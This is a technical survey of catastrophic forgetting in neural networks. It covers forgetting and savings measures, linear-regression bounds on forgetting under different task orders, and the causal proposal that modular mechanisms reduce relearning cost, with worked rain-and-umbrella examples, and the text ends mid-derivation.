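# Catastrophic forgetting on return to earlier data, and whether isolating changed mechanisms reduces it

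## What forgetting is and how the cost of returning is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on later data. For example, a network that has learned to transcribe German speech and then trains only on French tends to quickly lose its ability to transcribe German. Much of the research measures this loss and looks for ways to prevent it. When the network trains on German again, it may have to relearn the language from scratch, or it may have retained something that lets it relearn with less training. Which of these happens depends on what the French training changed inside the network and on how the two sets of data differ.

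The learner receives data from distribution A, then from distribution B, then from A again. A distribution gives the probability of each possible example, and a distribution shift is a change in those probabilities. The *return* is the point at which data from A comes back.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written here as θ. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples from A, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower that error, and moves every weight a small step that way:

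θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; A)

Here L(θ; A) is the average error on A, ∇L is its gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight), and η is the step size. After the shift, the same rule uses B instead of A, so no term in it refers to A. The rule moves a weight if doing so lowers the error on French, regardless of what that weight did for German.

### Origins of the problem

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in an experiment on arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports their results. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then on the 17 "twos" sums. Its accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually.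 In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and lost the first pairings only gradually. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of this contrast with human memory.

A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, gave similar networks standard memory tests that present items one after another. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from unseen ones as learning went on, and in some cases got worse.

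French traced both results to the fact that a network stores all its knowledge in the same weights. Sharing weights helps the network generalize to new examples, but it also means that any update can damage old knowledge. Psychologists call this conflict the stability–plasticity problem, because a memory has to take in new input without losing what it already holds. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) compared five kinds of remedy on tasks such as telling 200 bird species apart. All five did significantly worse than a network trained on all the data at once.

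### Four measures

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of an untrained network, θ₁ for the weights after training on A, and θ₂ for the weights after training on A and then B. Let Acc(θ) be the network's accuracy on test examples from A. Then the loss of performance on A is

F = Acc(θ₁) − Acc(θ₂)

McCloskey and Cohen reported this quantity, as have most later studies. It describes the network just before the return but doesn't measure how hard it is to regain the lost performance.

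For that, choose a target accuracy in advance and let N(θ) be the number of training steps on A that bring a network with weights θ up to the target. Counting examples instead of steps works equally well. The recovery cost is

R = N(θ₂)

A network may never reach the target in the time allowed. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) gives a small example, using networks of electrical resistors whose adjustable conductances serve as weights. Retraining on A after B restored most of the performance, but the error did not return to its earlier minimum within the same number of steps. R then has no value, and the level reached in the time allowed has to be used instead.

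Savings expresses the recovery cost as a share of what A cost the first time:

S = 1 − N(θ₂) / N(θ₀)

A value of 1 means that the network needs no retraining, 0 means that its earlier training on A does not speed up relearning, and a negative value means that relearning is slower than learning from scratch. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied human memory in the 1880s. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) applied it to neural networks in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, a reply to McCloskey and Cohen.

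The last measure uses the network's internal activity. A researcher freezes the weights, feeds in examples from A, and trains a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the right answer from one layer's activity. If the probe succeeds where the network's own output fails, the layer still carries information about A. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that probes often recover old tasks this way, a pattern researchers call shallow forgetting. In a related pattern, spurious forgetting, a few old examples or a different prompt restore the lost ability.

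A raw probe score is hard to interpret, because even a network that never saw A carries some information that is useful for it. Let φ be the weights of a network that trained on B alone. The share of A that is still readable is then

Q = (Probe(θ₂) − Probe(φ)) / (Probe(θ₁) − Probe(φ))

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of this kind for speech networks that learned one language and then switched to another. It set a network trained only on the first language at 100% and one trained only on the second at 0%. The probe's task was to identify speech sounds of the lost language, and the switched networks scored furthest above 0% in their lowest layers. A high Q shows only that the information is there, while N measures whether it makes relearning easier.

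An invented example shows why F alone is not enough. Two networks, P and Q, learn A equally well and lose it equally badly.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A after training on A | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on A after training on B | 15% | 15% |
| Forgetting, F | 80 points | 80 points |
| Steps to reach 95% the first time | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps to reach 95% on the return | 100 | 900 |
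| Savings, S | 90% | 10% |

This could happen if training on B changed only the last layer of network P, which turns internal features into answers, but rewrote the features themselves in network Q.

The two measures also diverge in real networks. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained small networks on pictures of clothing with four optimizers, which are variants of gradient descent. Training alternated between two pairs of categories, switching each time the network held 90% accuracy for five steps in a row. After the switch, accuracy on the first pair was below 0.001 with all four optimizers, so the measure F did not distinguish them. They still differed in how quickly the network relearned that pair compared with the first time, with plain gradient descent ahead and the popular optimizer Adam doing poorly. On handwritten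 digits, an optimizer named RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy, but plain gradient descent had the best relearning score. Ashley and colleagues recommend that studies of this kind always report both measures.

### Controls for a savings claim

The formula for S already contains one control, the fresh learner θ₀. Without it nobody knows what A costs to begin with. But a fresh learner cannot show where the savings came from. German and French share many sounds, and a network that has trained on French may well pick up German faster than an untrained one, even if it has never met a word of German before. A savings claim therefore also needs φ, the network that trained on B for as long and never saw A. With both controls in hand, the steps saved split into two parts:

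N(θ₀) − N(θ₂) = [N(θ₀) − N(φ)] + [N(φ) − N(θ₂)]

Training on B gives any learner a head start of N(θ₀) − N(φ) steps. Only the remaining saving, N(φ) − N(θ₂), is due to having learned A before. Suppose that in the invented example a network trained on B alone needs 120 steps to reach 95% on A. Network P's savings of 90% are then much weaker evidence of memory, because 880 of the 900 steps it saved came from B and 20 from A.

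Hetherington and Seidenberg dealt with this by adding new problems. They rebuilt the addition network, trained it on the ones and then on the twos, and finally trained it on the ones mixed with "threes" that it had never seen. Correct answers on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes through the set and 97.5% after five. The network did about as well on the threes over those five passes, so much of the gain must reflect a general readiness for addition problems. The savings appeared across the first 25 passes, where performance on the threes was significantly worse than on the ones. To check that the ones were not simply easier, they also trained a network on ones and threes together from the start, and found no significant difference between the sets.

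Their result does not always hold. French reports that later work found forgetting without such quick recovery, and he describes a parallel in animals. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They switched back no faster than they had first switched, so the original training apparently did not help them relearn the 40-second interval.

Plantinga and colleagues ran the full set of comparisons on a network trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. After 4,000 updates on French, it predicted 25.9% of German word fragments correctly. It scored 25.4% on scrambled audio, so it was getting almost nothing from the German sound. Once its French training was complete, they trained it on German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. It needed 14.3% fewer steps than a network that had only seen French, which is the comparison with φ. The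 advantage was 12.8% over a network that had learned English before French, which they included in case an early change of language helps whatever the language is. The earlier German training therefore helped, but the network had to repeat most of the work of learning the language.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, matched the learners even more closely, using single facts in a language model. He invented 576 facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium, and taught them to Qwen2.5-1.5B under different training histories. In one history the model read the fact itself. In another it saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" just as often but never together, and in a third it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All versions of the model then trained on a stream of about 3,000 other facts before relearning the originals.

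Forgetting was only partial, so the model that had read the true fact still favoured it somewhat when relearning began. Zhou therefore measured how much that model's preference for the right answer rose during the first 16 relearning steps and subtracted the rise for the model that had never seen the fact. The difference was positive in all three training runs. The model with the wrong-answer history showed no such advantage, which suggests that practice at answering questions about Myrorak does not explain the effect. Learning each fact in a separate pool of never-seen facts took just under four steps, and having learned a fact before cut about 0.7 of a step from that, or some 18%. The 18% is the study's least certain figure, because the never-seen pool contained different facts. The study covers only one small model and made-up facts.

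### Mechanisms, and the proposal under test

The measures so far treat A and B as two blocks of data that simply differ. Research on causality supplies a way to say *how* they differ. Take two variables, whether it rains and whether a passer-by carries an umbrella. Rain causes umbrellas, and closing umbrellas does not stop the rain. A *mechanism* is the probability distribution of one variable given its direct causes. Umbrellas have the mechanism P(umbrella given rain). Rain has no cause within this small model, so its mechanism is just P(rain). Multiplying the two gives the *causal factorization* of the joint distribution:

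P(rain, umbrella) = P(rain) × P(umbrella given rain)

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that a joint distribution over any number of variables is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. The *anticausal factorization*, P(umbrella) × P(rain given umbrella), gives the same joint probabilities for rain and umbrella. Either factorization is adequate for describing one fixed dataset.

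They come apart when something changes. An *intervention* is a change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. A city that bans umbrellas intervenes on P(umbrella given rain) and leaves the weather alone. Nobody has to intend the change, and the turn of the seasons counts too. Let distribution A be a dry summer and B a wet winter, with people equally willing to carry umbrellas in both:

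| | Summer (A) | Winter (B) |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| P(umbrella given rain) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(umbrella given no rain) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(umbrella) | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| P(rain given umbrella) | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| P(rain given no umbrella) | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Only the weather is different, which changes one number in the causal factorization (the top three rows) but all three in the anticausal factorization (the rows below).

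Schölkopf and colleagues expect this to be the normal case. Their *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis is that small changes of distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" in the distribution's causal factorization, so that "they should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". They derive it from the principle that mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that a change in one does not alter the rest. In one of their examples, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, but altitude determines temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. The hypothesis allows exceptions and does not specify how many mechanisms a given shift will touch. Whether a shift is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, expect changes to be sparse among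 high-level variables of the kind people have words for. They would judge a learner by how many examples it needs after a change of distribution. When the change is a return to A, that number is the recovery cost.

The proposal is to build a model from modules, parts with their own parameters that training can update separately, and to give each mechanism one module. When a shift changes few mechanisms, few modules need updating, so Schölkopf and colleagues expect such a model to need fewer examples to adapt. Bengio and colleagues made a mathematical case for this in 2019. The same reasoning applies when earlier data returns. When summer comes back, the umbrella module is still correct and only the rain module needs retraining, so the recovery cost should be small.

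The proposal does not prevent all forgetting. After the winter, the rain module holds 0.50, and the summer value is gone unless the model has stored it somewhere. A modular learner that had seen only the winter would also have a correct umbrella module and a rain module set to 0.50, so it would need just as many summer days to catch up. In this example N(φ) equals N(θ₂), and the entire reduction in the data needed comes from what A and B have in common. For the earlier summer itself to reduce the number of days needed, the model would have to keep the old version of the rain module and recognize when to use it again.

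## Mathematical analysis: why sequential training overwrites earlier learning

### Gradient conflict

A training step on B changes the loss on A, and a little calculus shows by how much. Write g_A for the gradient of the loss on A and g_B for the gradient of the loss on B, both at the current weights θ. A step on B moves the weights by −η·g_B. For small steps, the loss on A then changes by approximately

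ΔL(A) ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is the sum, over all weights, of the slope of the loss on A times the slope of the loss on B. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and the step on B also lowers the loss on A. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, the sum is negative and the loss on A rises. Researchers call this gradient conflict. Suppose a network has two weights, with g_A = (1, 2) and g_B = (1, −1). The dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so a step of size 0.1 on B raises the loss on A by about 0.1. Lowering the first weight would reduce both losses, but the second weight has to go down to reduce the loss on A and up to reduce the loss on B.

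A weight adds to this sum only if it affects both losses, so two tasks that used separate weights could not disturb each other. Ordinary networks share most of their weights between tasks. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses this sharing in a simplified network layer that stores each input feature, such as "yellow", as a direction in its activity. Features that never occur in B receive no gradient and keep their direction. Forgetting is worst for features that are active in both tasks but count towards an answer in A and against it in B. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also wear away features that B does not use.

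Measurements also show conflict between tasks. Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, split a set of small photographs into five tasks of two categories each and compared the tasks' gradients on shared weights. The cosine between different tasks' gradients was about −0.19, where 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. This conflict is mild, but it recurs over many training steps.

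Once a network has finished learning A, it is at a minimum of A's loss and g_A is close to zero, so the first step on B hardly changes the loss on A. But that step moves the weights away from the minimum, and from then on a step on A would move them back, against further steps on B. The gradients can therefore conflict even if the two tasks do not contradict each other. Some training methods remove the opposing part of each gradient before the update, and a later section covers how well they work.

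### Two tasks with a shared solution

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their model is linear, with weights θ, and predicts θ · x for an input x. It has more weights than any one task has examples, so many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. The main assumption is that at least one setting, θ*, fits all the tasks. Their motivating example is a pedestrian detector trained in one country after another. The streets differ between countries, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

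The smallest case has two weights and one example per task. Let a and b be the inputs of tasks A and B, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Let e = θ − θ* be the error in the weights. The loss on A is (a · e)².

Every gradient on A is a multiple of a, so training on A moves the weights only along a. Training stops when the error e satisfies a · e = 0. This removes the part of the error along a and leaves the part at right angles to a unchanged. Fitting a task therefore projects the error onto the directions that the task does not constrain. We scale the numbers so that the remaining error has length 1.

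Training on B does the same with b. The error that remains is at right angles to b and has length cos α. It is no longer at right angles to a, because a and b point in different directions. Its part along a has size cos α · sin α, so the loss on A after training on B is

cos²α · sin²α

At 45 degrees this is 0.25. It is zero at 0 degrees, because the two tasks are the same, and at 90 degrees, because training on B moves the weights in a direction that does not affect A.

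In the 45-degree case, training on B moved the weights closer to a setting that solves both tasks, shrinking the error from length 1 to about 0.71, but it raised the loss on A from 0 to 0.25. Returning to A helps because fitting a task can never lengthen the error. A second round of A and then B multiplies the length by cos α twice more, so the loss on A becomes cos⁶α · sin²α, or 0.0625 at 45 degrees. After n rounds, the loss on A is cos⁴ⁿ⁻²α · sin²α.

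| Angle between tasks | Loss on A after A, B | After A, B, A, B | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.063 | below 0.001 |
| 60° | 0.188 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Returning to earlier tasks repeatedly reduces forgetting at every angle, but most slowly when the tasks are nearly alike, because each fit removes very little of the error. The angle that causes the most forgetting is 45 degrees after one round, 30 degrees after two and about 13 degrees after ten.

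We can use the same example to calculate how many steps a model needs to relearn A. Suppose that each training step removes a tenth of the remaining error on the current task, the target loss is 0.01, and an untrained model starts with a loss of 1 on A. The angle is still 45 degrees, and the starting losses are averaged over all the directions in which the shared solution might lie. An untrained model then needs 22 steps to learn A. A model trained only on B starts at a loss of 0.5 and needs 19 steps. A model trained on A and then B starts at 0.25 and needs 16, so it saves six steps, three from training on B and three from having learned A before. On the second return to A, the loss starts at 0.0625 and the model needs 9 steps.

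With more weights and more examples per task, describing how two tasks relate takes a set of *principal angles* rather than a single angle. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of input directions, one from each task, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Evron and colleagues proved that training on B causes no forgetting of A, whatever the labels, exactly when all the principal angles are 0 or 90 degrees. This condition holds, for instance, when B's inputs cover every direction that A's inputs cover. They note that the result fits experiments on deep networks by Ramasesh and colleagues, who saw little forgetting when tasks were very similar or very different.

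### Arbitrary, cyclic and random task orders

With many tasks, whether forgetting fades depends on the order in which the learner fits them. Let T be the number of tasks and k the total number of times the learner has fitted one of them. Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average loss over the tasks seen so far, and look for the worst case over all sets of tasks that share a solution.

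If each task appears once and the order is unrestricted, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. In the two-weight example, suppose that after A the learner fits ten more tasks, each turned 9 degrees from the one before, so that the last is at 90 degrees to A. Each fit shortens the error by about 1%, and the loss on A ends at 0.78. If the learner had gone straight from A to the last task, the loss on A would have been zero. A slow drift can therefore cause far more forgetting than one large jump to the same final task.

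When the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, worst-case forgetting shrinks as the number of fits, k, grows. For two tasks, it is close to 1/(2e(k−1)), so it roughly halves when k doubles. For a cycle of three or more tasks, Evron and colleagues proved that after more than T cycles, where T is the number of tasks, the worst case is at least T²/(24ek) and at most T²/√k. They also proved an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/k but grows with the number of weights, d. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) lists a later upper bound by Kong and colleagues, T³/k, which does not depend on d. The gap between the T² in the lower bound and the T³ in this upper bound matters for a long cycle, though the worst case may rarely occur.

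*Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) gives a convergence bound for cycling through tasks in a fixed order. The Kaczmarz method, published in 1937, solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time, which is exactly what a linear model does when each task has one example. The bound is proportional to the sum, over all pairs of tasks, of the squared cosine of the angle between their inputs. One cycle solves every task when the inputs are all at right angles or all parallel. When the inputs are only weakly related, a fixed cycle is faster than a random order.

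A similar result holds for classification tasks. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) shows that, for suitable step sizes, the bound on the total loss falls with each full cycle through the tasks, even though the model may forget within a cycle. Deep networks trained on documents in a fixed cycle can even recover on a document shortly before it returns, as discussed with the experiments on trained networks.

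In a random order, the learner draws each task at random from the T available. Evron and colleagues showed in 2022 that expected forgetting is then at most 9d/k. This bound grows with the number of weights, d, so it is too loose to be useful for a modern network, which may have billions of them. Follow-up work in 2025 removed d and reached a bound of 1/k^(1/4). It did this by showing that fitting a whole task is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating on a random sample at each step, on a modified loss. It also covered random orders in which no task repeats. Forgetting still shrinks there as the number of tasks grows, so random ordering can protect earlier tasks on average even if the learner never returns to them.

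The rate then improved quickly. Dereziński and Dong reached 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026), and two months later they reported 1/k in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Leaving constants aside, after 10,000 fits the earlier rate and these two give 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) shows that no continual learning scheme can have a worst-case rate faster than 1/k. Its method reaches that rate by adding a penalty that holds the weights near their previous values more strongly with each task. Plain training matches it up to a constant factor.

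The 1/k rate is easiest to explain for tasks with one example of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, fitting a task reduces the squared length of the error by the loss on that task just before the fit. The squared length cannot fall below zero, so the sum of these losses cannot exceed its starting value. Their average over k fits is therefore at most 1/k of that value.

That bounds the average loss over the whole course of training, but a learner keeps only its final weights, and the loss might jump at the end. The proof rules this out by using the random order. Deleting any one fit from a random sequence of k+1 fits leaves a sequence with the same distribution as a random sequence of k fits. The proof compares the full sequence with all k+1 shortened ones and shows that the differences add up to at most three times the starting loss. The expected final loss is therefore at most 3/(k+1) of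 the starting loss. Gemini Deep Think suggested the link to a branch of operator theory, and ChatGPT Pro then proved the inequality.

In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (October 2026), Schliserman and Koren obtained the 1/k rate by a simpler argument and stated it for forgetting in linear regression. For smooth convex losses in general, they proved the rate up to logarithmic factors.

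All these results assume that one solution fits every task and that the loss has no local minima other than global ones. Evron and colleagues argue that very wide networks behave approximately like linear models during training, so the results would apply to them too. Networks that learn new internal features do not behave this way, so the theorems indicate what can happen in them but are not guaranteed to hold.

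### Three kinds of change

Whether a shared solution exists depends on what changed between A and B.

**The inputs change but the rule stays the same.** The detector's new country is an example. Each input has the same right answer in both distributions, so a model large enough to represent the correct function can do well on both A and B with a single setting of the weights. Forgetting is therefore avoidable in this case, although sequential training does not reach that setting at once.

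**The rule from input to output changes.** Suppose the same input has the answer +1 in A and −1 in B. A model without context must give the same prediction p in both. Its squared errors are (p − 1)² and (p + 1)², and their average is p² + 1, which is at least 1. Such a model must get A wrong if it gets B right, so forgetting is unavoidable. Evron and colleagues excluded such tasks in 2025 because forgetting the old task is useful in this case.

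Relearning A does not get faster either. In the step-counting example, a model that predicts −1 has a loss of 4 on A and needs 29 steps to bring it back to 0.01, compared with 22 for an untrained model that starts by predicting 0. Its savings are −32% on this and every later return.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) gives bounds on forgetting for tasks that each have their own best weights. It measures forgetting by how far the weights have moved from the best weights for earlier tasks. For strongly convex losses, which have a single best setting of the weights, more noise-free data lowers the bound, but never below twice the average squared distance between the best weights for the last task and those for each earlier one. When two tasks are fitted completely, forgetting equals the squared distance between their best weights, so the bound is too high by a factor of two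 but depends on the right quantity. The bound also rises whenever two tasks move further apart, whereas earlier exact results for linear models, by Lin and colleagues, show that forgetting sometimes falls.

**New outputs appear.** A classifier learns to tell 0 from 1 (task A), then 2 from 3 (task B), and must finally choose among all four digits. The correct label for each image never changes, so one function can serve both tasks and forgetting is avoidable in principle. But B's data contain no 0s or 1s, so a model that never gives those answers can still score perfectly on B.

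The classifier turns a score for each digit into a probability. On an image of a 2, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for 0 is p₀, the probability that the model gives to 0. This slope is always positive, so every training step on B lowers the score for 0. On an image of a 0, the slope is p₀ − 1, which is always negative. The two tasks therefore produce opposing gradients for any weight that shifts the score for 0 in the same direction on all images.

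The same distribution shift can change only a model's inputs or also the rule it must learn, depending on what the model predicts. In the umbrella example, a model that predicts umbrellas from rain gets more rainy days as input in winter, but its rule stays the same. A model that predicts rain from umbrellas must learn a new rule, because the probability of rain given an umbrella rises from 0.64 in summer to 0.94 in winter. What it learned in summer is wrong in winter, and it cannot be right in both seasons without knowing which one it is in.

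### How much context a model needs

Cheng tried to turn this need for context into a general law. Let the context c be any signal about which task is present, such as a task number, and let θ(c) be the weights that the model uses when it receives c. The *context capacity* C is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the context can pass on to those weights. Telling K equally likely tasks apart takes log₂K bits. Cheng's theorem states that average forgetting is at least

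(1 − C / log₂K) × F_max

where F_max is the forgetting of a model that retains only the latest task. If C exceeds log₂K, the lower limit is zero. With five tasks, log₂5 is about 2.3 bits, and a model with no context should forget as much as possible whatever its training method.

Cheng tested this on Split-MNIST, which splits images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. At the end, the model must choose among all ten digits. To find out whether a model uses its context, Cheng gave it the context of the wrong task and measured how much its accuracy fell.

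| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Uses context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 18.7% | 97.1% | no |
| Two penalties on changing important weights | 16.4–18.9% | 97.1–97.6% | no |
| Imitating the old model's outputs | 24.2% | 54.8% | no |
| Replay of 200 stored examples per task | 85.9% | 12.5% | no |
| CFlow, which transforms a learned starting set of weights | 92.4% | 6.1% | no |
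| Hypernetwork that receives the task number | 98.8% | 0.0% | yes |

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. When the hypernetwork was given the wrong task number, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, so it depended entirely on this context signal. CFlow also received a context signal, but its accuracy did not change when the signal was wrong.

Cheng concludes that context capacity predicts forgetting perfectly, but the table contradicts the theorem. Three methods with zero capacity forgot much less than the 97% the theorem requires, and CFlow forgot only 6.1%. The proof assumes that a model that cannot identify the current task will use the wrong weights and do no better than chance. This is false for digits, since one set of weights can classify all ten. The proof also drops a necessary term. The inequality before that step gives a lower bound of only about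 66% of F_max for five tasks without context, and replay and CFlow forgot far less than that too.

The comparison also favours the hypernetwork because Cheng trained it on all five tasks together, choosing a task at random in each of 200 rounds, so it never had to learn them in sequence. Its zero forgetting shows that a model with context can hold all five tasks, but not that it can learn them one after another. Context can also be hard to obtain. A version that inferred the task from the average and spread of pixel values worked on the digits, but on the photographs it reached 54.4%, compared with 77.7% when it was given the task number. Using loss gradients instead of pixel statistics raised this to 77.0%, but that requires some labelled examples from the task at test time.

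The paper also makes a separate, stronger argument. If the tasks are independent and the learner has access only to its current weights and the current data, the weights' information about A cannot increase while the learner trains on B. Since a finite set of weights holds a finite number of bits, a network that keeps learning unrelated tasks must eventually lose some of them. These experiments were far from that limit, since the ordinary network had about 235,000 32-bit weights, or roughly 7.5 million bits, for five simple tasks.

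The theorem's reasoning is sound when tasks contradict each other, because then the wrong weights do give wrong answers. Predicting rain from umbrellas in two seasons takes log₂2 = 1 bit of context, namely whether it is summer or winter. A model that receives this bit can hold both 0.64 for summer and 0.94 for winter. Whether training on winter data then changes the summer value depends on how many weights the two seasons share.

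## Mathematical analysis: when only one causal mechanism changes

Evron and colleagues' theorems treat each task as a whole. The causal proposal predicts more specifically that after a shift in a single mechanism, only one module needs relearning. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical argument for this. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) confirms the prediction for one kind of shift and finds counterexamples for another.

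Both papers study a cause X and its effect Y, each with a fixed list of possible values. The causal model has one module for P(X) and another for P(Y given X). The anticausal model has one for P(Y) and another for P(X given Y). After training on distribution A, both models fit it perfectly, and then data from distribution B start to arrive.

Let X be whether it rains and Y whether a person carries an umbrella, in a city whose seasons differ more than those in the earlier example. Distribution A is the wet season, when it rains on 80% of days, and B is the dry season, when it rains on 20%. In both seasons, people carry an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of days without rain.

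### The zero-gradient proposition

A model's loss on one day is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that day's rain and umbrella. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the causal model's loss splits into one part per module:

loss = −ln P(X) − ln P(Y given X)

If the modules share no parameters, each trains only on its own part. The model stores each probability p as a *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no event, a training step changes the logit by the step size times (outcome − p), where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

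After the wet season, the module for umbrellas on rainy days is set to 0.9. A rainy day with an umbrella raises its logit by 0.1 times the step size, and a rainy day without one lowers it by 0.9 times the step size. In the dry season, 90% of rainy days still bring an umbrella, so the average change, in units of the step size, is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Rain is now rarer, so these updates happen less often, but they still cancel on average.

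Bengio and colleagues proved this in general. The expected gradient on a module's parameters is zero under three conditions:

- the module learned its mechanism correctly in the first round of training;
- it conditions on the true direct causes of its variable;
- the shift left that mechanism unchanged.

The proof uses the fact that a module's probabilities always add up to 1. If the data follow the module's current probabilities, the average slope of its log-probability equals the slope of that sum, which is zero because the sum is constant.

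The table applies the calculation to both models on the first day of the dry season.

| Stored probability | Wet season | Dry season | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal model* | | | |
| P(rain) | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| P(umbrella given rain) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| P(umbrella given no rain) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| *Anticausal model* | | | |
| P(umbrella) | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
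| P(rain given umbrella) | 0.97 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| P(rain given no umbrella) | 0.31 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Both models start the dry season with a loss 0.83 nats above the lowest possible value (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). In the causal model, the whole excess comes from the rain module. In the anticausal model, 0.50 comes from the umbrella module and 0.33 from the module that predicts rain from umbrellas. A small step of size η lowers the causal model's loss by about 0.36η and the anticausal model's by about 0.28η.

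### The parameter count

Bengio and colleagues used the proposition to estimate how many examples each model needs. Suppose each variable can take K values. A distribution over K values has K − 1 free parameters, because its probabilities must sum to 1. A table for P(Y given X) has one such distribution for each of the K values of X, so it has K(K − 1) free parameters.

If only P(X) changes, the causal model has to re-estimate K − 1 parameters. The anticausal model has to re-estimate all K² − 1 of its parameters, because both of its modules, P(Y) and P(X given Y), depend on P(X). With K = 10, the counts are 9 and 99. Bengio and colleagues assumed that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They noted that the causal model's advantage shrinks when P(Y given X) changes instead, with counts of 90 and 99.

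The count is right for a learner that discards the modules it knows to be out of date and re-estimates them from scratch. By a standard result in statistics, fitting d free parameters to n examples leaves an expected excess loss of about d/(2n) nats. To reduce this to 0.01 nats, such a learner needs about 450 examples with the causal factorization and 4,950 with the anticausal one. The causal learner needs fewer because it keeps its old P(Y given X). If it also re-estimated that module from the new data, the two models would be identical, since both would assign each pair of values a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

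Gradient descent instead starts from the old weights and changes them a little at a time, without identifying which modules are out of date.

### Distance instead of count

Le Priol and colleagues pointed out that the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent usually do not depend on the number of parameters at all. They depend on how far the weights have to travel. Let δ be the squared distance from the starting weights to the nearest weights that fit the new distribution. For a convex loss, a step of size η shortens the squared distance, on average, by at least 2η times the current excess loss, minus a noise term of at most η²G². Here G is the greatest length that the gradient from a single example can have. The squared distance starts at δ and cannot fall below zero, which limits how much excess loss the learner can incur along the way. After t steps, the average of the weights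 visited so far satisfies

expected excess loss ≤ δ / (2ηt) + ηG² / 2

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side equals G√(δ/t), so G²δ/ε² steps are enough to bring the excess loss down to ε. G is the same for the causal and anticausal models, so their guarantees differ only through the squared distance δ, and the number of steps grows in proportion to δ.

An upper bound describes the worst case, so comparing two upper bounds does not prove which model is faster. Le Priol and colleagues therefore ran simulations, in which models that started closer to their target tended to have a lower loss after 100 steps.

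For the umbrella city, the distances are easy to work out. The rain logit moves from ln 4 to −ln 4, or from 1.39 to −1.39, which gives the causal model a squared distance of 2.77² ≈ 7.7. The two conditional logits of the anticausal model follow from Bayes' rule, which for the umbrella days reads

logit P(rain given umbrella) = logit P(rain) + ln(0.9 / 0.1)

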